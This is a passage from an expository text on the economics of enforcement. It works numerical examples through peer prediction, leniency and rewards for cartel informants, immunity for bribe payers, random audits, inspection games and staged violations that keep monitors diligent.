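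If violations are rare, honesty is not an equilibrium. Suppose 5 per cent of cases are violations and each witness judges a case correctly 80 per cent of the time. A witness then thinks she saw a violation in 23 per cent of cases (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), usually by mistake. When she does, the chance that the other witness, if honest, will also report one is only 30 per cent. If agreement pays 1, she expects 0.30 from reporting what she saw and 0.70 from denying it. Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a payment for agreement would lead her to hide it.

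### Paying for a better prediction

Miller and colleagues propose treating each report as a forecast of what the other witness will report, and paying for the forecast's accuracy. They use a strictly proper scoring rule, a formula that pays more, on average, for an honest forecast than for any other.

In the example with 5 per cent violations, the enforcer treats the answer "violation" as a forecast that the other witness has a 30 per cent chance of reporting a violation, and "no violation" as a forecast of 21 per cent. Under one such rule, the enforcer pays the witness 2q − q² − (1 − q)², where q is the forecast probability of the answer the other witness actually gave.

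| Witness's answer | Payment if the other reports a violation | Payment if the other reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| No violation | −0.26 | 0.91 |

A witness who thinks she saw a violation now expects 0.577 for reporting it and 0.558 for denying it. One who saw none expects 0.671 for telling the truth and 0.652 for inventing a violation. Honesty pays more in both cases, provided the other witness is honest, and neither witness has to calculate anything. The enforcer must know how common violations are and how accurate the witnesses are. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating such figures from past reports.

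But the advantage of honesty is only about 0.019. If accusing someone costs the witness 4, as in the earlier examples, the enforcer must multiply all the payments by about 215. The best and worst payments would then differ by about 250, when the fine is 40. The enforcer can add a constant to every payment so that no witness owes money, but this makes the scheme more expensive.

Always answering "no violation" also remains an equilibrium. If both witnesses do this, each earns 0.91, while honest witnesses earn an average of 0.65.

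### Subtracting the matches that would happen anyway

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses other cases to remove the reward for empty agreement. Suppose Dina and Emil both judge case 1, while Dina also judges case 2 and Emil case 3. The enforcer pays Dina 1 if they agree on case 1, and takes away 1 if her answer on case 2 matches his on case 3. Cases 2 and 3 are unrelated, so how often those answers match shows only how often the two would agree without looking.

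If both witnesses always answer "no violation", their answers match on the same case and on different cases, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. They also earn 0 on average if they answer by tossing coins. If they answer honestly and half of all cases are violations, their answers match 68 per cent of the time on the same case and 50 per cent of the time on different cases, so each earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average.

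If only 5 per cent of cases are violations, honest witnesses still match 68 per cent of the time on the same case. But each now answers "no violation" 77 per cent of the time, so they match on different cases with probability 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.646. Honesty earns 0.034. With v for the share of cases that are violations and a for the witnesses' accuracy, the average payment is

$$2(2a-1)^2\,v(1-v).$$

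(The formula printed in Dasgupta and Ghosh's paper leaves out the 2.) The last column of the next table shows how much the enforcer must pay per match if looking into a case costs the witness 1.

| Share of cases that are violations | Match on different cases | Honesty earns | Constant silence earns | Payment per match needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 0.565 | 0.115 | 0 | 8.7 |
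| 5% | 0.646 | 0.034 | 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.673 | 0.007 | 0 | 140 |

The incentive shrinks as violations become rare, because two witnesses who both report no violation give little evidence that either one looked. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge that the payment tends to zero as one answer becomes nearly certain. An enforcer can compensate with larger payments, but only if it knows a minimum for how often violations occur.

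Retaliation raises the required payment further. If a witness loses 4 by accusing someone, the payment per match must be at least 11 when half of cases are violations, 27 when 5 per cent are, and 116 when 1 per cent are. A reward of 5 was enough in the earlier example, where the enforcer could check the report.

The rarity of violations also limits what the enforcer learns from honest answers. When 5 per cent of cases are violations, a single witness's report of a violation is correct only 17 per cent of the time. Even if both witnesses report a violation, the chance that it happened is 46 per cent, which is too low for most standards of proof.

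Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that looking carefully and answering honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium in their model pays more, even if some witnesses are more accurate than others. Two witnesses who both reversed every answer would earn the same as honest ones, though they seem to have little reason to do so. If there is any chance that each case has one trustworthy witness who is right more than half the time, honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium, even if the enforcer doesn't know who that witness is.

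### One witness, or none

All these rules need a second person who knows something about the same case. Miller and colleagues show that this causes a problem when people report in sequence and the enforcer compares each report with the next. Nobody follows the last witness, so she has no reason to tell the truth, and no reason to report at all if reporting has any downside for her. The witness before her then can't rely on her answer, and the same problem affects each earlier witness in turn. They solve it by putting the last three witnesses in a ring, comparing each one's report with another's, and keeping all three reports secret until everyone has answered.

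A ring doesn't help the clerk who was alone with her superior when he demanded a bribe. The enforcer could compare her answer with that of a colleague who was elsewhere, but the colleague's answer doesn't depend on what happened in the room. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the clerk then earns 0 on average whatever she says. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that with a scoring rule, a constant answer does at least as well as an honest one if the answer used for comparison is unrelated to what the witness knows.

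In the running example, half of all violations have a witness. If one in five of those also has a second witness, peer prediction can be used for only 10 per cent of violations. Even if both witnesses always report and the enforcer fines 80 per cent of those they accuse, the expected fine is 0.1 × 0.8 × 40 = 3.2, far below the gain of 10 from a violation.

If nobody saw a violation, the people the enforcer asks can honestly say they know of none. Their answers match, so the enforcer pays them the same as if no violation had happened.

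### Collusion and shared mistakes

Suppose two witnesses secretly toss a coin for each case and both report the result. Their reports always match on the same case and match half the time on different cases, so each witness earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. That is nearly three times what honest witnesses earn when half of cases are violations, and about 15 times what they earn when 5 per cent are.

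Dasgupta and Ghosh rule this out by assuming that witnesses don't know whose answers the enforcer will compare with theirs. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison at random after everyone has reported, and sending an outside expert when the answers look suspicious. They also note that if each witness's payment comes out of another witness's account, the witnesses can't all gain by colluding, but they leave open whether some could gain at the expense of the rest. These measures suit an online platform with thousands of reviewers but are much weaker on a night shift of four, where everyone knows who else was there.

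Witnesses can also agree for the wrong reason without planning to. The method assumes that their errors are independent given the facts, so that one witness's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. If both repeat the same rumour, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of cases are violations, they earn 1 − 0.646 = 0.354, ten times as much as two witnesses who look for themselves. When both report a violation, an enforcer who treated their reports as separate observations would put the chance of a violation at 46 per cent, although the actual chance is 17 per cent.

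A witness who has heard the rumour but seen something different would then do better to report the rumour. Miller and colleagues compare this with an employee who tells the boss what the boss already thinks. They propose asking about each kind of information separately, so here the enforcer would ask the witness both what she saw and what she heard. This works only if the enforcer can anticipate everything that might help a witness guess another witness's answer.

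A different problem arises when a witness has a stake in the outcome. Miller and colleagues note that payments can be made large enough to outweigh any conflict of interest up to a chosen size. *Evidence Markets* (2026) studies markets where people bet on an outcome and also submit evidence about it. It warns that peer prediction's guarantees don't fully carry over when the people who verify the evidence are also betting.

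### Cases that differ

Subtracting matches on different cases works only if the cases are alike. Suppose the enforcer pools two departments, one where half of the cases are violations and one where 5 per cent are. Witnesses who always answer "violation" in the first department and "no violation" in the second, without examining the cases, match every time on the same case and half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5. Honest witnesses earn about 0.14.

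The enforcer can prevent this by comparing cases only within a department, but then it has fewer to compare. An accusation against a chief executive may have no comparable case. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) proposes a mechanism that needs only a fixed number of cases, and *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies how much data such methods require.

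Witnesses need many cases too, because the payment for any single case depends mostly on luck. When 5 per cent of cases are violations, an honest witness has a 24 per cent chance of gaining 1 on each case and a 21 per cent chance of losing 1. After 100 cases, her total still has roughly a one in four chance of being below zero, although she and the other witness could have guaranteed themselves zero by always answering "no violation".

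A witness who dislikes risk might stay silent for that reason. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that existing mechanisms assume people value every extra point equally. This assumption fails when, for example, students care only about their final letter grade. The paper proposes a stricter standard, stochastic dominance, under which honesty gives a witness at least as good a chance as lying of reaching any given score. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers higher scores. Miller and colleagues discuss an older remedy, which is to pay witnesses in lottery tickets for a fixed prize so that each point adds equally to the chance of winning.

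*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method that needs many witnesses instead of many cases. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the highest scores go to answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose hundreds of employees judge one case, with the same 5 per cent rate and 80 per cent accuracy. If there was a violation, about 80 per cent report one, but on average they predict that 29 per cent will. If there was none, about 20 per cent report one, and the average prediction is 23 per cent. The correct answer is more common than predicted in both cases, so a witness can score well by reporting a violation even if she expects to be in the minority.

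Dasgupta and Ghosh object that the method's guarantees require the number of people judging each case to grow without limit. Few violations have hundreds of witnesses, and one that did would probably not stay secret for long. A later version works for small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh note that people receive the maximum payment under it if they all give the same answer without looking at the case.

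### Scoring reports against later events

An enforcer who can't check a report now may learn the truth later. For example, a bank may suspect that a transfer is money laundering, and a court may confirm it a year later. The enforcer can then compare the report with the facts instead of with another report, so witnesses gain nothing by agreeing on an answer that turns out to be false.

In *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026) design such a scheme for banks that pool their suspicions about customers. Each bank sees only part of the money's route, so sharing helps all of them. But a strong warning can lead to costly investigations, reveal information to competitors and annoy customers whose accounts are frozen. Each bank therefore has a reason to understate its suspicions and rely on the others.

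In effect, a bank reports the probability y that a transaction is illicit. Once the truth is known, the bank receives a credit of 1 − (y − x)² against its regulatory penalties, where x is 1 if the transaction was illicit and 0 if not. If the bank believes the probability is 0.6, it expects a credit of 0.76 for reporting 0.6 and about 0.746 for reporting 0.48. On average, misreporting lowers the credit by the square of the difference between the report and the bank's belief, so a small understatement lowers it very little.

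The scheme assumes that audits, court orders or defaults elsewhere will reveal the truth independently of the bank's own report. If only one bank could ever notice a transaction and it stayed silent, nobody would discover that the bank should have reported it.

The chance that the truth emerges must not depend on the report, and it must also be the same for illicit and innocent transactions. Suppose investigators confirm half of the illicit transactions but clear only a tenth of the innocent ones. A bank that believes a transaction has a 0.6 probability of being illicit then does best by reporting 0.88, because about 88% of such transactions that count towards its credit will be illicit. If the regulator scored only confirmed laundering, the bank would do best to report a probability of 1 every time.

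Ni and colleagues simulate several arrangements with artificial transaction data. They measure welfare as a percentage of what an ideal planner with access to all the banks' data could achieve.

| Arrangement | Welfare | Illicit transactions missed |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 53.7% | 21.9% |
| Compulsory sharing without scoring | 56.4% | 21.4% |
| Voluntary sharing without scoring | 61.8% | 20.7% |
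| Sharing with scored reports | 87.3% | 10.4% |

In Ni and colleagues' simulation, a legal duty to share does only slightly better than no sharing, because banks can comply while understating what they suspect. They call this a "backfiring mandate" even though it does no worse than no sharing. Their proof that sharing can be worse than none concerns voluntary sharing under intense competition, and assumes that such competition makes reports almost uninformative. For compulsory sharing, they show only that it can do worse than scored sharing when the costs to banks and customers are high enough.

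The simulation is also weak evidence that scoring would make real banks report honestly. Ni and colleagues compared honest reporting with underreporting by setting the banks' behaviour themselves, instead of letting the banks respond to the credits. Their theory works best in large groups, where one bank's report hardly affects how many investigations it faces, but the simulation has only seven participants.

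## When the only witnesses are the offenders

Some violations, such as a price that two firms agree on over dinner, have no witnesses except the people who committed them. Spagnolo points out in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* that a lone offender can make sure nobody is watching, but partners have to coordinate and monitor each other, so they collect evidence of each other's offences. Since these violations always have a witness (w is already 1), enforcers try to get more witnesses to report (raise r). They do this through leniency, which reduces or cancels the sanction for an offender who reports.

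### What immunity changes

Suppose two partners each gain 10 from a violation and each face a fine of 40. If neither reports, the enforcer still has a 0.1 chance of finding out, so each expects to pay 4. Each also keeps future profits worth 12, which both lose if either reports. If both stay silent, the partnership is therefore worth 10 + 12 − 4 = 18 to each.

Without leniency, a partner who reports keeps the gain of 10 but pays a fine of 40 and gives up future profits, which leaves him with −30. He would need a reward of 48 to do as well as by staying silent, and that is more than the other partner's fine. With immunity, he pays no fine and keeps the 10. The smallest sufficient reward then falls to 8, which is the future profits he gives up (12) minus the expected fine he escapes (4).

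Immunity without a reward doesn't tempt a partner who is certain that the other will stay silent, but few offenders can be certain. Suppose only the first to report receives immunity, and each has an even chance of being first if both report. Each then expects 10 − 20 = −10, while a partner who stays silent as the other reports ends up with −30. With t for the chance that the other partner reports, silence is the better choice only if

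$$18(1-t) - 30t \ge 10(1-t) - 10t,$$

which requires t to be no more than 2/7, or about 29 per cent. A partner who fears betrayal more than that should report first.

This fear can deter offenders even if the enforcer would never discover anything by itself. With no chance of outside detection, the threshold is 37.5 per cent, and doubling the fine to 80 lowers it to 23 per cent. In the laboratory, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2014, *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*) found that when the first to report received immunity, a high fine strongly deterred cartels even with no chance of outside detection, apparently because participants feared that their partners would report them.

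### Rewards between 8 and 20

A reward makes reporting attractive even to a partner who trusts the other completely. The next table shows what the partners can expect at different rewards if only the first to report receives one.

| Reward | Each partner, if both stay silent | Informer, if the other stays silent | Each partner on average, if both report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 10 | −10 |
| 8 | 18 | 18 | −6 |
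| 12 | 18 | 22 | −4 |
| 20 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| 24 | 18 | 34 | 2 |

At a reward of 12, each partner does better by reporting, whatever the other does. Both can foresee this, so each expects to lose 4 by taking part in the violation. Neither takes part, and the enforcer has no reward to pay.

If the reward is 20, the pair breaks even by offending in order to report, since 10 + 10 + 20 equals the partner's fine of 40. Above 20, they make a profit, which they can share by taking turns as the informer. The reward must therefore be at least 8 and less than 20.

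These limits assume that testimony always leads to a conviction and that the enforcer pays only one partner. If testimony led to the other partner's conviction 80 per cent of the time, and the enforcer paid only after a conviction, the range would shrink to between 10 and 15. If both partners could collect a reward and immunity, any reward would make the offence more profitable. The limits also assume that the informer keeps his gain of 10. If the enforcer took back that gain from both informers and convicted partners, the range would run from 17 to 40.

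In *Divide et Impera* (2004), Spagnolo proposes rewarding the first informer with the fines that the other offenders pay. He shows that this can deter every offence with a fine of limited size and no investigations. In the example, rewards between 12 and 20 would deter the pair even if the enforcer had no chance of detecting them by itself. Without leniency, the fine would have to be 220 to deter them at a detection rate of 0.1, and no fine would be enough at a rate of zero.

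Spagnolo argues that groups can't exploit a reward by taking turns to report if the reward is no larger than the others' fines. In the example that limit would be 40, which is too high because the pair also keeps the 20 it gained from the offence. His broader explanation for the low fine is that a cartel must be stable as well as profitable. Its members can't enforce their agreement in court, so each must expect to gain more by sticking to it than by betraying the rest. An enforcer can often make betrayal the better option with sanctions far too small to make the cartel unprofitable.

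Most leniency programmes only reduce or cancel the fine, but since 1991 Italy has offered amnesties, protection and economic benefits to former mafia members who cooperate with the courts. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues argue in *Accomplice-Witnesses and Organized Crime* that fighting organised crime sometimes requires rewarding informants.

### When leniency makes offending cheaper

Self-reporting can also save money when the offender acts alone. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed that a violator will confess if the reduced fine is no more than the fine he expects to pay by staying silent. Someone who faces a 0.1 chance of a fine of 40 will accept a fine of 4 for confessing. Deterrence is unchanged, and the enforcer no longer has to investigate those who confess, but it must keep checking everyone else or nobody would have a reason to come forward.

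Motta and Polo (2003) explain in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* that a cartel needs a larger discount because a firm that confesses also gives up future profits it might have kept by staying silent. For the two partners, the acceptable fine is 4 − 12 = −8, which is the same reward of 8 as before.

But a larger discount also reduces what a cartel expects to pay. In Motta and Polo's model, an authority reviews some industries each period and then tries to prove that the firms colluded. Firms can agree to stay silent or to confess as soon as a review begins, and every firm that confesses pays the reduced fine. After a conviction, they compete for one period and then start colluding again.

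Suppose each firm earns 10 per period by colluding and nothing by competing. A firm that undercuts its partners earns 20 once. Each firm values each period at 80 per cent of the one before. The fine is 40, and if no member of the cartel talks, the authority proves its case 90 per cent of the time. Motta and Polo's conditions then give these results.

| Share of industries reviewed | No leniency | Immunity for every firm that confesses |
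|---|---|---|
| 20% | Firms collude and stay silent | Firms collude and confess if reviewed |
| 40% | No collusion | Firms collude and confess if reviewed |
| 70% | No collusion | No collusion |

At a review rate of 40 per cent, leniency creates cartels that the full fine would have prevented. At 20 per cent, the cartels exist either way, but leniency leads them to confess, so the authority convicts them all and has more time to review other industries. With these numbers, firms won't confess even for full immunity unless the authority succeeds in proving more than 45 per cent of its cases against silent cartels.

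Motta and Polo conclude that an authority with too little money to prevent collusion should offer full immunity, even to firms that come forward after an investigation has begun. In their model, immunity offered only before an investigation has no effect. Spagnolo attributes such results to the assumption that a firm no longer risks conviction once it undercuts its partners. If the firm still faced an expected fine of 4, it could avoid that fine by undercutting its partners and reporting the cartel at the same time, so immunity before an investigation would make undercutting more attractive.

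The two models also differ on who should receive leniency. Spagnolo would restrict it to the first informer, while Motta and Polo found in an earlier version of their model that this restriction made the programme worse. Motta and Polo mainly wanted to get firms to confess during an investigation, whereas Spagnolo mainly wanted to prevent cartels from forming. In the example of the two partners, each could confess and keep 10 if both received immunity, but would lose 10 on average if only the first to confess received it.

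### Evidence from American and European cartels

The US Department of Justice introduced leniency for cartels in 1978, but officials had wide discretion and few firms applied. In 1993 it made full immunity automatic for the first firm to report before an investigation. It also allowed immunity during an investigation if officials did not yet have enough evidence for a conviction. According to Spagnolo, applications increased more than tenfold. He warns that this increase, like other counts of reports, doesn't show whether violations fell.

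The number of detections over time gives some information about hidden cartels. Suppose 100 cartels are active, 10 new ones form each year, the authority detects 10 per cent of active cartels a year, and cartels end only when detected. If leniency doubles the detection rate without deterring anyone, detections rise from 10 to 20 a year and then gradually fall back to 10, because in the long run the authority can't detect more cartels than firms form. If leniency also cuts the number of new cartels to 6 a year, detections eventually fall to 6, below the original 10.

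Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, built a model of this kind and applied it to every American cartel indictment and information report (another form of criminal charge) over 20 years. His results are consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. Brenner (2009), using similar methods, found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced leniency in 1996. The European programme was less automatic than the American one of 1993, which may explain part of the difference, but the two jurisdictions differ in other ways. For example, only the American authorities could send managers to prison.

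These methods can't test a policy that no government has tried, and they estimate how many cartels form, not what happens to prices. A government could reduce the number of cartels and still leave customers worse off if the remaining cartels charged more.

### Fines, leniency and rewards in the laboratory

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, could observe both cartels and prices. Participants played the managers of two competing firms over many periods. In each period they could form a cartel by discussing prices before setting their own. Each earned 100 if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. A participant who undercut a partner's price of 9 by charging 7 earned 296, while the partner earned 20.

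The researchers compared four sets of rules. One had no enforcement, another had fines, a third added leniency for the first participant to report, and the last added a reward paid from the other participant's fine. Participants could report before their partner saw their price, so they could undercut their partner and report at the same time.

Bigoni and colleagues found that fines reduced the number of cartels but raised average prices, because the remaining cartels charged more. Participants reported partners who had cheated, even though they had to pay a fine themselves, and the threat of this punishment helped cartels keep prices high. Leniency prevented more cartels than fines alone and led to lower average prices, but prices were no lower than with no enforcement. The cartels that survived were more stable, apparently because participants expected very low prices after a betrayal.

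With rewards, average prices fell to the competitive level. Some participants still formed cartels, but mostly to collect the reward at their partner's expense, and these cartels almost always ended quickly because one side reported them. In the earlier example, most of these participants would correspond to a partner who joins to betray the other, not to a pair that has agreed to share the reward.

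The result may depend on how much participants can say to each other. In an earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007), rewards deterred no more cartels than leniency did, but participants played only one round. Bigoni and colleagues let participants discuss prices only through a structured exchange, so participants couldn't make promises about reporting. *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence* (Brisset and Peterlé, 2025) reports that in more recent experiments with free communication, leniency deterred no more cartels than ordinary enforcement. Managers of real cartels can also talk freely, so this is a serious reason to doubt the result.

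### Damages that immunity doesn't cover

An informer who escapes the fine may still have to compensate customers. The truck manufacturer MAN was the first to report a European cartel and paid no fine, but Spanish courts have ordered it to pay millions of euros in damages. Compensation has the same effect on an informer as giving up the gain. If customers could recover 10 from each of the two partners, the smallest sufficient reward would rise from 8 to 17.

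Brisset and Peterlé tested this problem with pairs of participants who could communicate freely. Once an investigation began, a cartel in which neither firm reported had a 75 per cent chance of being detected, and each firm was fined 5 if it was. The first firm to report paid only 1. At the full cartel price, each firm's share of the damages was 4.5. If both firms reported, each had an even chance of being first. These rules give the following average payments.

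| Who pays the informer's share of damages | Each firm pays if both report | Each firm expects to pay if both stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| No damages | 3 | 3.75 |
| The informer | 7.5 | 7.125 |
| The other firm | 7.5 | 7.125 |
| A public fund | 5.25 | 7.125 |

Damages give the two firms a reason to agree to stay silent. Shifting the informer's share of the damages to the other firm doesn't help, because each firm is equally likely to be the one that pays. A public fund financed by fines restores the advantage of reporting.

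In the experiment, damages reduced leniency applications, as the model predicts, and the fund partly reversed the decline. But participants also formed more cartels when they faced damages, although the extra liability should have deterred them. The model does not predict this increase, which the fund also reduced.

### Punishing only the person who takes the bribe

A bribe involves two people who can testify, but the law often treats both as offenders. Basu (2011) proposed that when an official demands a bribe for something the payer is already entitled to, only the official should be punished and the payer should get the money back.

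Suppose an official demands 10 for a licence that a driver has earned. If reporting would expose the driver to a fine of 40, she pays and says nothing. If she is immune and a report is sure to succeed, she gains by reporting as long as the trouble and expected retaliation cost her less than 10. An official who foresees this won't ask for the money.

A driver who needs the same official again next year may have more than 10 to lose by reporting. The proposal also works badly if the driver failed her test and is paying a bribe to get the licence anyway. She would lose the licence by reporting, so she stays silent, and immunity only removes the penalty for paying the bribe. An enforcer therefore has to know who was entitled to a licence before it can decide who should be immune. Even where the distinction is clear, some people who refused to pay because it was illegal might start paying.

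Dufwenberg and Spagnolo (2015) examine Basu's proposal and a version of it that gives immunity only to payers who report. Under that version, a driver who pays and keeps quiet would still risk a fine. In a laboratory test, Abbink and colleagues (2014) found that immunity for payers could reduce demands for bribes, but that weak financial incentives and retaliation by officials undermined the effect.

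Spagnolo describes a model he developed with Buccirossi in which leniency can also make a corrupt deal easier to enforce. Suppose the driver who failed her test pays in advance for a licence worth 10, and each side faces a 0.1 chance of a fine of 40. Without leniency, the official can keep the money and do nothing, because reporting him would cost her 40. If informers are immune, a cheated driver will report him to escape her own expected fine of 4, so he issues the licence. She then stays quiet, because a 0.9 chance of keeping the licence, less the expected fine, is worth 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 to her. A reward above 5 would prevent the deal, because she would report him whether or not he issued the licence.

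### When officials can also extort

*Petty Corruption and Citizen Reports* (Angelucci and Russo, 2017) studies a problem created by paying officials to refuse bribes. Entrepreneurs need a permit and should get one only if they follow a regulation, such as a pollution limit. An official checks each applicant, but the government sees only whether he grants the permit. He can take a bribe from someone who broke the rule, or threaten to refuse the permit to extort money from someone who followed it.

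Suppose a permit is worth 10 to an applicant. If the government pays officials 5 for each refusal, they have a reason to refuse everyone who won't pay them more than 5, including applicants who followed the rule. A flat wage removes that reason to extort, but officials will then sell permits to applicants who broke the rule. If applicants don't report, the government in the model does best to tolerate this bribery.

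Angelucci and Russo propose letting applicants report their own violations before the official decides. An applicant who confesses is refused a permit but may receive a small payment, and her official receives a bonus, say 12. Otherwise, the official receives a flat wage.

An official who has discovered a violation now turns down any bribe up to 10, because he can expect the bonus instead. The applicant can't buy the permit and expects a refusal, so she might as well confess. An applicant who followed the rule neither pays nor confesses. The official then earns the same wage whatever he decides, so even a small risk of punishment makes him grant the permit.

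The government doesn't need to check the confessions, since an applicant who confesses gives up a valuable permit. Angelucci and Russo compare the scheme to parking enforcement in British towns that pay contractors for uncontested tickets and offer drivers a discount for paying early. But if 20 of 100 applicants confess, the government pays officials 240 in bonuses, so the scheme is worthwhile only if the regulation prevents enough harm to justify that expense. Officials might also recruit people who don't want a permit, have them apply and confess, and share the bonus with them, much as the two partners could offend in order to report.

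### Crime inside a firm

An employer who tolerates an employee's safety violation also sets that employee's pay, so the two are not equal partners. In *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, Angelucci and Han (2015) ask how an authority should treat each of them when the employee confesses. In their model, the violation benefits the employee and harms the employer, who may still find it too expensive to prevent.

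They find that the employer should receive only partial amnesty, while an employee who is indifferent to risk should receive full amnesty. Suppose an audit has a 0.1 chance of leading to fines of 40 for the employer and 20 for the employee, so their expected fines are 4 and 2. If the employee is immune when he confesses, an employer who wants his silence must pay him 2 to cover his expected fine. Silence then costs the employer 6 instead of 4, so the authority can fine the employer almost 6 after a confession and the employer will still prefer that the employee confess.

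Amnesty also makes the violation more tempting to the employee, so the employer may have to pay more to prevent it. Angelucci and Han still find that the authority can use amnesty to increase deterrence without more audits.

If the employer discovers the violation first, Angelucci and Han would reduce the employer's fine but punish the employee in full, which gives employees a stronger reason to confess before they are caught. Existing programmes often do the opposite. A firm that qualifies for immunity under the American leniency policy of 1993 also secures it for the managers and employees who cooperate.

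That policy may suit cartels better than safety violations, because a firm often needs its managers' testimony to prove a price-fixing agreement. Managers who expected punishment might destroy the evidence or persuade the firm not to report. A separate reward for employees who report would also put pressure on the firm. In a model by Aubert, Kovacic and Rey (2006), which Spagnolo reviews, such rewards increase the number of people a cartel member must pay to stay silent. If six employees know about a cartel and each could gain 3 by reporting it, the firm must pay them 18 in total to stay silent. The firm may respond by telling fewer people or by keeping the same staff for longer, even when replacing them would make it more efficient.

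## Violations nobody saw: audits, paid monitors and planted violations

Neither leniency nor rewards can deter a lone violator whom nobody sees, because he has no partner or witness who could report him. If only one violation in five has a witness (w = 0.2), the expected fine in the running example is 6.4 even when every witness reports, while the violator gains 10. The enforcer has to make up the 3.6 difference without testimony, most directly by auditing acts that nobody has reported.

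### How many audits close the gap

Suppose the enforcer audits a share a of all acts, chosen at random, and an audit always finds the violation and leads to the fine. Testimony already leads to a fine for 16 per cent of violations, so an audit changes the outcome only for the other 84 per cent. The violation stops paying if

$$(0.16 + 0.84a) \times 40 \ge 10, \qquad\text{or}\qquad a \ge \frac{3.6}{0.84 \times 40} \approx 0.107.$$

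The enforcer must therefore audit about 10.7 per cent of all acts. Most of these will be lawful, because the enforcer can't tell in advance which acts are violations. The general condition is

$$a \ge \frac{g - w\,r\,s\,F}{(1 - w\,r\,s)\,F}.$$

| Situation | Expected fine from testimony | Share of acts to audit |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in five has a witness, and all witnesses report | 6.4 | 10.7% |
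| The same, but an audit finds only half of violations | 6.4 | 21.4% |
| The same as the first row, but with a fine of 50 | 8 | 4.8% |
| One violation in five has a witness, and 40% of witnesses report | 2.56 | 19.9% |
| No violation has a witness | 0 | 25% |

An audit costs money whether or not anyone breaks the rule. If the inspector's time for each audit costs 0.3, auditing 107 of every 1,000 acts costs about 32, and the enforcer has to keep spending this even after violations stop. A reward costs very little once violations stop, because there are none left to report. While violations continue, the enforcer can pay the reward out of the fine. A reward is therefore usually cheaper where it can deter violations by itself.

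At w = 0.2 the reward can't do this, but it still reduces the number of audits. If 40 per cent of witnesses report without pay, the enforcer needs 199 audits per 1,000 acts. A reward of 10, which was enough to get every witness to report in the earlier example, makes 92 of those audits unnecessary, worth about 28 in total. Random audits also help witnesses, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, because a violator can't be sure whether the inspector came because of a report or by random selection.

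### A monitor with nothing to find

These figures assume that inspectors carry out the audits. An inspector can tick a box without opening the crate and send the enforcer the same form she would have sent if she had looked and found nothing. A flat wage gives her no reason to look. The enforcer could instead pay her for each violation she finds and can prove.

Suppose it pays her 5 for each one, and each check costs her 0.3. If she checks every act, nobody breaks the rule. She then earns nothing and loses 0.3 on each check, so she stops checking. Violations become profitable again, which gives her something to find, and she starts checking again. The next table shows what each side gains, with w = 0.2 and every other witness reporting.

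| | The monitor looks | The monitor doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Someone breaks the rule | Violator −30, monitor 4.7 | Violator 3.6, monitor 0 |
| Nobody breaks the rule | Violator 0, monitor −0.3 | Violator 0, monitor 0 |

In every cell, one of the two would gain by acting differently. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, traces work on these games to 1962, when Melvin Dresher studied sampling inspections for arms control agreements.

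In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options. If the monitor looks with probability m, the expected payoff from breaking the rule is 3.6(1 − m) − 30m, which is zero when m is about 0.107. If a share v of acts are violations, her expected payoff from looking is 5v − 0.3, which is zero when v = 0.06. So she checks about 10.7 per cent of acts, and 6 per cent of acts are violations.

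The monitor checks 10.7 per cent of acts, the share that the audit calculation required, yet violations continue. This is because she has not committed to checking that share and would stop if violations disappeared. An enforcer who could commit to auditing that share, or slightly more, would deter all violations.

| Change | Share of acts checked | Share of acts that are violations |
|---|---|---|
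| None | 10.7% | 6% |
| The fine rises from 40 to 50 | 4.8% | 6% |
| The violation brings 12 instead of 10 | 16.7% | 6% |
| The monitor earns 10 per catch instead of 5 | 10.7% | 3% |
| Looking costs 0.15 instead of 0.3 | 10.7% | 3% |

A heavier fine doesn't reduce violations here, because the monitor responds by looking less often, unless the fine reaches 62.5, when testimony alone is enough and the game ends. Higher pay for the monitor does reduce violations, but it can't safely exceed 30 per catch. Above that, the monitor and a violator could arrange a violation, pay the fine of 40 out of the violator's gain of 10 and the monitor's pay, and share what was left. With pay capped at 30, at least 1 per cent of acts are still violations.

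### Staging violations in secret

The monitor keeps looking as long as 6 per cent of the acts she checks contain a violation, and she earns the same whoever committed it. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that makes use of this. The enforcer secretly stages some violations and pays the monitor for finding them. Looking is then worthwhile even if nobody else breaks the rule, provided that

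$$\text{share staged} \ge \frac{\text{cost of looking}}{\text{pay per catch}} = \frac{0.3}{5} = 0.06.$$

At exactly 6 per cent the monitor is indifferent between checking and not checking, so the enforcer would in practice stage slightly more. It can wait until people have acted, pick 107 of the 1,000 acts for her to check, and stage six or seven violations only among those. She earns about 32 for finding them, which just covers the cost of her checks. If the enforcer also charged her 5 for each staged violation she missed, staging 3 per cent would be enough, but she would then need a basic wage to make the job worth taking.

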